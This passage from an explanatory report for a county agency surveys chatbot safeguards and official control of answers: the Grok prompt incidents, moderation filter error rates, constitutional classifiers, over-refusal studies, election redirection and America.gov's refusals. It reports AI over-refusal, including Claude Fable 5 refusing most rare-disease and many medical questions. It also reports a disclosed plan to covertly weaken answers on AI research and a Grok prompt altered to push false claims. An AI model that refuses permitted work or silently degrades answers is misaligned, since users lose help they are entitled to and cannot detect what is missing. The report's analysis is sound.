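In the second, much more conspicuous case, the Grok bot that answers posts on X began on 14 May to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the killing of white farmers, in reply to posts on unrelated subjects such as a baseball player's earnings. xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the normal review, but did not name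 the person responsible. These replies had largely stopped within a day. xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from editing them without review and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

In July, the bot praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. This time, xAI blamed a software update rather than an employee. It said the update, made late on 7 July, had brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. They told the bot not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to match the tone and language of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this led the bot to repeat the extremist views of the users it was replying to. Users saw the posts immediately, and xAI suspended the bot's replies on the afternoon of 8 July. It later removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish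 the new prompt.

The measures from May did little to prevent the failure in July. A review of employees' edits may miss old text that a change in other code brings back. Publishing the prompts did not help either, because the wording that xAI blamed had never been in its public repository.

A few days later, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's statements on a controversial subject when asked for its own opinion. Willison reproduced this with a question about Israel and the Palestinians and found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to do so. xAI said Grok could identify the company that made it and was trying to match that company's views. To correct this slant, which the prompt had not caused, xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

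### What incidents and experiments can each show

The Grok cases show how prompts change inside a company, which no experiment using researchers' own prompts can show. Few researchers, for example, would have designed a test in which an update reactivates forgotten instructions. The cases also show how well a company's controls work under pressure and how quickly it responds when they fail.

The Grok incidents are much weaker evidence about the size of an effect. Nobody put the same questions to two versions of Grok that differed only in the suspect instruction, and outsiders can no longer query the bot as it was on those days. Almost everything known about the causes comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a rogue employee or an old piece of code. Outside diagnoses can also be uncertain. Willison first guessed that the July failure came from different lines than the ones xAI blamed.

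The three known cases, all at one company in one year, also cannot show how often such changes happen. People noticed the February instruction because they could read it, and the other two changes because the bot's replies were absurd or hateful. If an employee had made Grok slightly more favourable to one side of a tax debate, each reply would have looked normal, and people might never have noticed the change.

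Researchers can isolate the effect of an instruction by asking the same question many times with and without it. Bućan and colleagues have released their prompts, answers and code, so others can check the calculations or repeat the test on newer models. But an experiment shows only what the chosen prompts can do, not whether any vendor uses similar ones.

Neither kind of evidence directly covers the case that matters most to an agency, in which a mild, hidden instruction affects free-form answers to a political question. The personas were not mild and were not tested on free-form answers, the Grok incidents had no comparison group, and Anthropic's analysts were deciding how to assess a farm programme. The county can partly fill this gap for its own chatbot. Before it changes a prompt, it can ask the photo-identification question many times under the old and new versions, in each language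 it offers and with users who reveal different politics. People from both sides can then compare the answers without knowing which version produced them.

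## What do safety instructions and moderation filters prevent, and what do they withhold?

Safety instructions, safety training and moderation filters can all prevent harmful answers, but each also blocks some harmless requests. An agency therefore needs to know what share of harmful requests and what share of legitimate requests each safeguard blocks.

### Safety rules in the system prompt

A student on a Harvard course in AI safety compared safety prompts with safety training, using two small open-weight models derived from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. One had little safety training, while the other, RealSafe-R1, had extra training to refuse harmful requests. The student ran each model without a system prompt, then with seven prompts built from three texts: about thirty specific rules, a list of eight principles, and a few sentences asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

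One test compared RealSafe, a model with extra safety training, with a model that had little. It used 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sounded suspicious, such as how to write a dubious-looking email to test a company's spam filter. With a suitable prompt, the model with little safety training came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate on harmful requests. It refused about half as many harmless requests as RealSafe in the hardest group, and a fifth to a tenth as many in the other groups. RealSafe refused at least 98% of the hardest harmless requests, so its extra training may have taught it to refuse almost anything that sounded suspicious.

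The comparison is rough because the two models were built on different base models, so training may not explain the whole difference, and because the results varied a lot over only three runs. The student also tried the prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the prompts, all three refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The wording that caused the least over-refusal on the hardest requests differed between models, so an agency that moves a safety prompt to a new model should repeat its tests.

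Deployers can also cause over-refusal by copying broad rules. One of Google Cloud's sample prompts tells a model to avoid detailed descriptions of human deaths, tragedies and disasters. A county library's chatbot that used this prompt might give evasive answers about the Holocaust or a local flood. The retailer's sample described earlier also bans discussion of public safety, which would be a poor rule for a county that wants to tell residents how to evacuate.

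### Keeping a chatbot to its task

Many deployers want a chatbot to refuse even harmless requests outside its job. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as booking medical appointments. They gave each assistant 50 questions that it should answer and 3,351 exam questions on other subjects that it should refuse. They then reworded the off-topic questions to look relevant to the assistant's job.

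Most models answered questions about their own job but were bad at recognising the disguised ones. To try to fix this, Lei and colleagues followed the user's message with a sentence telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The table gives results in English for five of the models before and after this change.

| Model | On-topic questions answered | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
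|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 84.6% → 86.2% | 24.0% → 96.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% |

With the reminder, Llama refused many more off-topic questions and still answered almost as many on-topic ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma also refused many more off-topic questions, but they began to refuse many on-topic ones too. The effect could also depend on the language. With the reminder, Mistral's 24B model answered slightly more on-topic questions in English, but in Hindi the share it answered fell from 67% to 19%. A county that tested only in English would not discover that its chatbot was failing to answer most on-topic questions from residents who write in Hindi.

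Two of the strongest models at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, refused at least 95% of the disguised questions without any reminder, so a deployer with a strong model may gain little from adding a reminder. Lei and colleagues argue that a model that answers a forbidden but harmless question cannot be trusted with more complex policies. That is a reasonable warning, but most of these failures would do a county little damage, since the chatbot would only have helped someone with an exam question.

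### How a moderation filter decides

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how commercial moderation services usually work. The deployer's software sends a piece of text to a classifier, which returns a score for each category it covers, such as hate speech or violence. The software treats the text as a violation if any score is above a threshold. The deployer usually chooses the threshold and what happens next.

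Moderation software can block the text, replace it with a stock message or redirect the user, for example to an official website or another model. It can also send the case to a person or a more accurate classifier. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the widely used Perspective API, advises against leaving the decision entirely to software because classifiers make mistakes.

Even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless messages if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

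harmful messages stopped = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

harmless messages stopped = 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995

harmful share of everything stopped = 950 ÷ (950 + 4,995) ≈ 16%

About five out of six blocked messages are harmless. This is because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces thousands of mistakes.

The deployer can change the balance by moving the filter's threshold. The next table adds two other invented settings for the same filter and million messages.

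| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless wrongly flagged | Harmful stopped | Harmful missed | Harmless stopped | Harmful share of stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 950 | 50 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Low | 99% | 2% | 990 | 10 | 19,980 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops 150 more harmful messages and 3,996 more harmless ones, or about 27 harmless messages for each harmful one. Lowering it from middle to low stops about 375 more harmless messages for each additional harmful one. Stopping that many harmless messages may be acceptable if a missed message could help someone make a nerve agent, but it would be absurd for a filter against swearing.

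The share of a filter's blocks that are correct depends as much on the mix of messages as on the threshold. If half of the million messages were harmful, as is often the case in test sets, the middle setting would stop 475,000 harmful messages and 2,500 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its blocks would be correct. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that 99% of a filter's blocks were correct in testing, even if most of the county residents the filter blocks have done nothing wrong. The county should ask for the two error rates and apply them to its own traffic.

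### Filters against weapons questions

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its "constitutional classifiers", filters that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a "constitution", a written list of rules describing what is allowed and what is not. The rules allow Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemical weapons.

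Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a first prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to defeat it but refused many legitimate requests. The company then built a less restrictive version. In Anthropic's automated tests, 86% of attacks obtained a harmful answer without classifiers and 4.4% did with them, according to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The new version increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The accompanying paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), based the refusal figure on 5,000 conversations from claude.ai. The increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

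*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computation and works in two stages. First, a small program called a probe reads numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer, which adds very little computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines both the user's message and the answer, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

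Anthropic ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because users still get an answer if the second stage finds nothing wrong. The extra computation fell to about 1%.

Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. However, Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, including any that were harmful. In their own comparison, they also give a refusal rate of 0.073% for a system of the earlier design. From that rate, the drop is only about a third.

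The evidence on security is encouraging, though the comparison of weaknesses found is thin. People paid to attack the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, while attackers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four on average. If each attempt had that same independent chance of success, attackers would find one or none by luck about 12% of the time. It is more persuasive that nobody found a single method that worked on all eight test questions, which attackers had managed with the earlier design.

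These filters cover a narrow class of extremely harmful requests, for which Anthropic could write fairly precise rules, and would not block milder content such as insults.

### Missing hate speech and blocking replies to it

Hate speech is harder to define, and the same word can appear in an attack, a news report and a victim's complaint. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services on four collections of text in which half the examples were hateful. The table covers two of these collections. Civil Comments contains long, mostly explicit reader comments, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and indirect insults.

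| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | Social Bias: harmless flagged | Social Bias: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

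Google's service missed very few of the hateful reader comments, but only because it flagged most of the harmless ones too. On another collection, half of which was machine-written or otherwise indirect hate speech, it labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic. Only 200 were, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts.

Hartmann and colleagues found that the moderation services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black". That would explain why the services both missed hate speech and blocked legitimate posts about the same groups. They may let through a coded insult that contains no such word, but block a post that condemns racism or reclaims a slur if it contains several. Both errors affected speech about LGBTQIA+ people. A resident who quotes a slur while asking the county how to report a hate crime could be blocked for the same reason.

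A better threshold could solve part of this problem. Some services ranked texts fairly well by hatefulness but set the threshold in the wrong place, and Hartmann and colleagues want vendors to give customers more guidance on setting it. But if a classifier scores a complaint about racism as more hateful than a polite racist remark, no threshold can flag the remark without also flagging the complaint. The vendor would have to retrain the classifier, or a person would have to read the text.

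The services have probably changed since 2024, so the table is a poor guide to which one to buy now. An agency could still repeat Hartmann and colleagues' method, which requires only the services' inputs and outputs.

### Over-refusal on health and military questions

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest recent case of a filter withholding useful answers. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave it eight sets of medical and biological questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. They used the API without a system prompt, so no deployer's instructions could have caused the refusals.

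Fable 5 refused 17.4% of a set of US medical licensing questions, 20.0% of questions about research abstracts and 41.5% of questions about tissue images. It refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases in a test of rare-disease diagnosis. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused none of those cases and at most 0.4% of any other text set. Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the refused rare-disease cases to remove the instruction to act as a clinical support system, but Fable 5 still refused 91% of them. Many of the refused cases described inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria.

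The refusals also distorted the model's apparent accuracy. On the licensing questions, Fable 5 scored 79.7% if refusals counted as wrong, the lowest of the four models, but 96.6% on the questions it answered. The second figure would overstate its accuracy if it had refused the hardest questions, but the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so most of those questions were not especially hard.

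Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026). It could not yet reliably separate ordinary questions from dangerous ones, and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic later retrained the classifier on rewritten rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. In the company's own testing, biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. It still blocks work such as virology and drug design for most users.

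Retraining a classifier can achieve more than changing its threshold, because a better classifier may wrongly flag fewer messages without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally catches dangerous requests but gives no figure, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from letting more harmful messages through.

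Over-refusal on health questions was rare in other 2026 tests. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused ten and Fable 5 refused three, while no other model refused any. Opus 5's refusals were mostly of questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google on medical questions in nine languages and found overall refusal rates from 0% to 0.44%. GPT-4o, which had the highest rate, refused nothing in English but 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. An agency is therefore more likely to find over-refusal by testing models on the subjects and in the languages it uses than by looking at an average refusal rate.

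Refusals can be a much larger problem for defence agencies. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1 refused 26% of one set of military questions and Google's Gemma 3 27B refused 49%. None of these studies covers legal or historical questions, so they don't measure how often a model refuses to explain an eviction notice or a massacre.

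A model that helped everybody would have a refusal rate of zero, so a low rate is not good in itself. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research, therefore includes a separate set of 15 requests that a model should refuse. An agency can build a similar set from its own examples.

### Is it safer to redirect than to answer?

Developers often choose to have their models withhold answers about elections and send users elsewhere. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Google's Gemini answered only 2% of election questions without doing this. ChatGPT answered far more but made mistakes, such as stating that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, when Belgium does. The study concludes that strict and consistent moderation is the better choice unless developers find another effective safeguard.

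More recent error rates support this caution. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Voting procedure is particularly risky because, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out, the rules differ between states, and often between counties, and may change from one election to the next.

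However, redirecting is safer only if people reach the right information afterwards. Suppose 100 residents ask a question that the chatbot gets wrong 36% of the time. If it answers, 36 are misinformed. If it sends them to the official site and 70 find the answer there, the other 30 remain uninformed. Redirecting is probably better in this case, since people who know they lack an answer can keep looking. But if the chatbot's error rate were 5%, answering would misinform five people, while redirecting would still leave 30 without an answer. The case for redirecting weakens as models improve, unless each error is extremely harmful.

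The county can also have its chatbot give the answer and link to the page that confirms it. Commercial products often omit the link. States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 responses from ChatGPT and Google AI in late 2025 and early 2026. Accuracy had improved, but the products directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. The county has less reason to withhold the answer if it connects its chatbot to its own register of polling places.

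Some questions have no suitable official source. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, but linked to voter guides when she asked for help from well-regarded progressive groups. This was a good outcome, because a county election office could not have recommended a candidate. By contrast, a chatbot that answers the 2020 fraud question only with a link to the election office withholds a factual answer, and the resident may conclude that the matter is still in dispute.

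Redirection can also be inconsistent. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), ChatGPT refused 10% of questions about the European Parliament election in the consumer product but none through the API. Microsoft's Copilot refused 20% of those questions but none about the US presidential election. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small model, refused to estimate public opinion of Kamala Harris but not of Donald Trump. Refusals are not neutral if they protect only one candidate from unflattering answers.

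### Refusals, omissions and substitutions

A user who gets a visible refusal at least knows that something is missing and can rephrase the question, look elsewhere or complain. The user may still wrongly conclude, for instance, that an ordinary question about medication is dangerous.

When a model silently omits information, the user gets an answer that looks complete. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page system card, a document on the model's safety, that it would secretly weaken some answers about building advanced AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* notes that the rule targeted work such as building the systems that train the largest models, rather than all AI research.

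Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation and its admission that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust before release. The company had thought it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms. But secrecy undermined the argument about false alarms, because users cannot report a mistake they cannot see. A programmer who received deliberately poor code might have spent days looking for the fault in their own work.

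Training or a prompt can also cause omissions by discouraging a subject without forbidding it. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) calls this approach "soft censorship" and finds that most developers appear to have adopted it for political content. Studies that count refusals can miss these omissions. *HealMed*, for example, counted a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information, so a model that described a drug but left out the dose would have counted as answering.

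A substituted answer comes from a different source than the user expected. If a filter stops a message to Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the user sees a notice and that the app labels the reply with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. The filter also reads attached files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger it.

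The label matters because the replacement is less capable in some subjects. Without the label, a user might trust the answer too much, or blame Fable for Opus's mistake. Evaluators can also be misled. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded a switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested.

A county that builds on the API has to arrange all this itself. Anthropic does not switch models automatically there, and a blocked request returns a code with the reason for stopping. In the July tests by Okonkwo and colleagues, most of the refused specialist questions returned no text. If the county's software ignores the code, a resident who asks about a child's metabolic disorder may see a blank reply and assume the website is broken. If the software switches to another model without a label, the resident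 gets an answer but cannot tell that a filter blocked the original request.

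## Does government control make answers more accurate?

Officials can influence a chatbot's answers by complaining to its vendor, choosing the documents it reads, writing its instructions or requiring companies to refuse certain questions. Accuracy improves if they correct a wrong deadline, for example. If they put a whole subject off limits, the chatbot may stop giving correct answers as well as wrong ones. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, and few of these include accuracy measurements from both before and after officials stepped in.

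### America.gov's first days

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot meant to become the main entry point to federal services. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models, draws on about 29,000 government websites, and links to the official pages that support each answer.

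Reporters soon asked the chatbot about the 2020 election. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it told the news agency AFP that official federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". It gave the Associated Press (AP) a similar answer, adding that prosecutors had pursued isolated election crimes. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) lists other replies that contradicted the president. The chatbot attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions and cited the constitutional rule against electing anyone president more than twice.

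The site began refusing questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch, replying to AP that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when AP asked whether Congress had impeached Trump and whether he had a felony conviction, although both are on the public record.

At about 9:15 the next morning, an Axios reporter asked the chatbot who had won in 2020, and it replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results" (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). It also declined to say where Barack Obama was born, a question it had answered correctly the day before. When AFP repeated its fraud question that day, the chatbot refused to answer. But it still contradicted Trump on inflation, telling AFP that official price data did not support his claim of the "worst inflation" ever under Biden.

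A colleague of Lotz in Arkansas was getting the correct election result that same morning, and Lotz was getting it too by the time Axios published its story in the afternoon. In *We now have a website to navigate questions about our government*, a column published on 2 October, Bruce (2026) asked the chatbot whether Biden had won. It answered yes, by 306 electoral votes to 232. In reply to a second question, it said that official records showed no proven fraud that changed the outcome.

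### What could have caused the refusals

The public does not know why the answers changed. The White House said it would keep updating America.gov to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) reports that the White House responded on launch day, after a CNN fact-checker asked about the answers that contradicted Trump. In its statement, the White House promised updates in general but did not confirm that anyone had ordered the refusals.

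Some coverage went beyond the evidence. Fortune's headline on the AP story said the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, but the article shows only that the replies changed during Trump's speech. Tech Times UK's *Trump's New AI Chatbot Challenges His Viral Claims* (2026) claimed, without evidence, that the system had begun "altering its code in real time".

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question about a disputed election may be close to what a model treats as too political, so the model sometimes answers it and sometimes refuses. Gemini and Grok may handle the question differently. The site may also reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible. She added that the site's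 guardrails could be shaping its answers to suit the president or his party.

Chance could easily explain why two people got opposite answers on the same morning. If the chatbot randomly refused such questions half the time, there would be a one in eight chance of three refusals in a row, which Lotz got on three subjects. Stored answers could repeat a refusal to many people, but a model or filter would have to produce it first. Neither chance nor stored answers explains well why refusals appeared within hours of embarrassing publicity and had largely stopped a day later.

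An official might have ordered the chatbot to avoid the 2020 election and then reversed the order. Or somebody might have added a reasonable instruction against political commentary, which the models applied too broadly. In one test from Florida, the chatbot responded differently to "Who won the 2020 election?" and to a question about what federal sources said about the result. That difference fits a broad instruction slightly better than a filter that blocks any mention of the election, but it could also be due to chance.

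Dated copies of the system prompt would show whether anyone had changed the instructions, but not whether someone had adjusted a filter or sent more questions to a different model. GSA did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the guardrails, and the chatbot answered that it could not share its internal instructions.

The reported tests also do not show whether the refusals favoured one party, because most of the questions concerned Trump or claims he disputes. A tester could have asked whether Congress had impeached Bill Clinton as well as whether it had impeached Trump. A refusal to answer either question would probably have come from an overly broad rule about politics, whereas an answer only to the Clinton question would have been much stronger evidence of a slant.

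### Accuracy through official documents

America.gov's accuracy probably comes more from its documents than from any rule about politics. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas told AFP that initial analyses had found the chatbot's answers generally "evidence-based" and backed by government records, even when those records contradicted the administration. Its answers could contradict the president because federal agencies had already published the facts, and its links let readers check them.

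This design also gives agencies a less visible way to change answers. The reply on global warming began by citing "federal climate-science pages". If an agency rewrote or deleted those pages, the chatbot's answer could change without any edit to its instructions.

Official documents can also be out of date. Tech Times UK describes a screenshot in which America.gov's chatbot called Trump, the sitting president, a "former president". The chatbot may have drawn on a page written between his two terms, though the screenshot does not show the cause. Many people shared the site's early answers because they contradicted Trump, but an answer could contradict him and still be wrong, as this one was.

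In his order setting up the site, Trump promised that people would receive "accurate answers". A handful of questions from reporters is too small a sample to show how often the site's answers are accurate. Errors could do more harm from 2027, when the government plans to let people apply for services such as Medicare and passports through the site. Someone given the wrong enrolment deadline, for example, could lose their health cover.

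### Correcting Grok's ballot deadlines

In August 2024, the chief election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Elon Musk because the chatbot Grok had given false information about state ballot deadlines shortly after Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Fernando (2024), in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot*, reports that the officials complained that Grok kept repeating the errors for ten days. Only paying subscribers to X could use Grok at the time, but the officials said that people had shared its false answers on several platforms and that these answers had reached millions.

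The officials asked X to direct users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. X chose Vote.gov instead, and Grok began to direct users there for accurate and current information, in a notice above its answers to election questions. The officials thanked X and described both sites as trustworthy.

This is a good example of officials using their knowledge to fix a factual problem. State law sets ballot deadlines, so anyone could check the complaint, and users could see the notice. The officials asked for a change instead of ordering one, which avoided most of the legal problems of government pressure on a company.

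However, the notice appeared above Grok's answers and did not correct them, so a user who did not follow the link could still read a wrong deadline. Fernando reports no test of how many people followed the link or whether later answers about deadlines were right. The notice also did not address the fake images of candidates that people were making with Grok.

Chatbots still make similar mistakes. For its September 2026 report, ISD tested the consumer versions of six models, including Grok 4.3. It asked 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, and five for each state about past controversies or disputed claims. ISD (2026) described the answers as often outdated, unclear or inaccurate. McQue reported a separate test of seven chatbots in which 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. A complaint about one error evidently does not keep later models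 accurate, so election officials would have to test them again before each election.

### A federal website that linked to Grok

In February 2026, realfood.gov, the federal website for new dietary guidelines, invited visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food". Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk's Grok* reports that the link led to the public version of the chatbot on xAI's website. After Nextgov/FCW asked about it, the administration replaced the word "Grok" with "AI" but kept the link.

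A White House official described this version of Grok as an approved government tool and said AI could help people apply the guidelines to their own lives. The White House and the two departments involved did not say whether a contract covered the link, why they had chosen Grok or what guardrails would keep its answers accurate. Nothing they disclosed suggests that the government had written its own instructions for Grok or connected it to official nutrition documents.

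The government therefore lent its authority to answers that xAI controlled. xAI could change the advice visitors received by changing the public prompt, without any federal official knowing. A visitor who got a wrong answer about salt might reasonably blame the health department, which had no evident way to correct it.

The National Design Studio also built this site. It later designed America.gov to draw on official pages and link to them, which gives the government more control and makes answers easier to check. Nobody has published a comparison of the two chatbots' accuracy on nutrition. The studio could easily do one by asking both chatbots the same questions, using ones that the guidelines answer directly.

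### China's required refusals

China regulates the answers of commercial chatbots much more directly. Its national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a set of requirements that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. These requirements specify how a company should test its model.

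Under the 2024 requirements, a company compiles three banks of questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions to test whether the model's answers contain prohibited or otherwise risky content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the country's image, discrimination and violence. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, culture, geography and history.

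The company then draws a sample from each bank. At least 90% of the sampled answers from the first bank must be acceptable. The minimum sample from each of the other two is 300 questions. With samples of that size, the model must refuse at least 285 (95%) of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 15 (5%) of the questions it should answer.

The limit on wrongful refusals is sensible because it prevents a company from passing simply by making its model refuse every sensitive question. America.gov would have benefited from a similar limit. But neither refusal rate measures whether answers are true. A company whose model refuses too often may train it to give officially acceptable answers instead, and those answers could be false.

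Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu examined both possibilities in a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China and five from OpenAI and Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. DeepSeek was also less accurate, with an inaccuracy rate of about 22%, compared with at most about 10% for the models from outside China.

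The study cannot show what the national standard achieved, because the models it tested are older than the standard. Chinese and American models also differ in their training data, and their developers may make political choices that no rule requires.

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in opinions. They asked nine models about 24 political issues, wording each question three ways, and took the majority answer as each model's position. Another model classified the answers. People checked a sample of 60 classifications and agreed with 58.

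DeepSeek's answers supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China, which covered minority rights, Xinjiang, Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands. The other eight models' answers mostly opposed it, although Gemini and Mistral matched DeepSeek on Tibet, and Mistral also matched it on artificial islands. DeepSeek matched the majority on all of the remaining 19 issues except the Kuril Islands, which Russia and Japan both claim.

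That contrast makes it unlikely that DeepSeek has unusual political opinions in general. It does not prove that officials caused the difference, since a model trained on more Chinese state media could behave the same way. Testing both hosted and downloaded copies of DeepSeek could help locate the cause. Some of the questions, such as whether China's rule over Tibet is justified, are contested, so a pro-government answer is not necessarily a factual error.

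### What the UK found when it measured answers

The UK government tested its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, with invited users before a wide release. In this early trial, the chatbot used material on the government's website to answer questions. The Government Digital Service published the results in January 2024. Nearly 70% of the users who responded found the answers useful, and just under 65% were satisfied.

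In the service's own, less favourable assessment, the answers did not reach the standard of accuracy that GOV.UK requires, and the chatbot invented information in a few cases. The assessment also found that some users underestimated the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. For the same reason, a polling-place error on the county's website could mislead more residents than the same error on an unfamiliar site.

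To improve accuracy, the service proposed searching GOV.UK better for relevant pages and giving users more help to ask clear questions. Neither measure requires officials to decide which political subjects people may ask about. The trial used early technology, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate a current model would be with the same documents. The trial did show that a government can report its chatbot's failures as well as users' approval of it.

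### Correcting facts and choosing subjects

Officials are most likely to improve accuracy when they correct something that others can check. The five election officials complained about answers on ballot deadlines, which can be checked against state law. A rule against "political questions" blocks questions because they are sensitive, even if the chatbot answers them correctly. It can therefore remove the most reliable answers on a site, such as the certified result of an election.

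Such a rule can even make a chatbot look more accurate. In the invented example below, a government chatbot answers 100 questions. Officials then ban the subject of 15 of those questions, all of which the chatbot had answered correctly.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 90 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 80% |
| After the ban | 75 | 8 | 17 | 75% | 32% |

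The ban corrects no errors, but the hallucination rate falls from 80% to 32% if the evaluator counts refusals as abstentions. Officials should therefore report refusals caused by a rule separately from abstentions.

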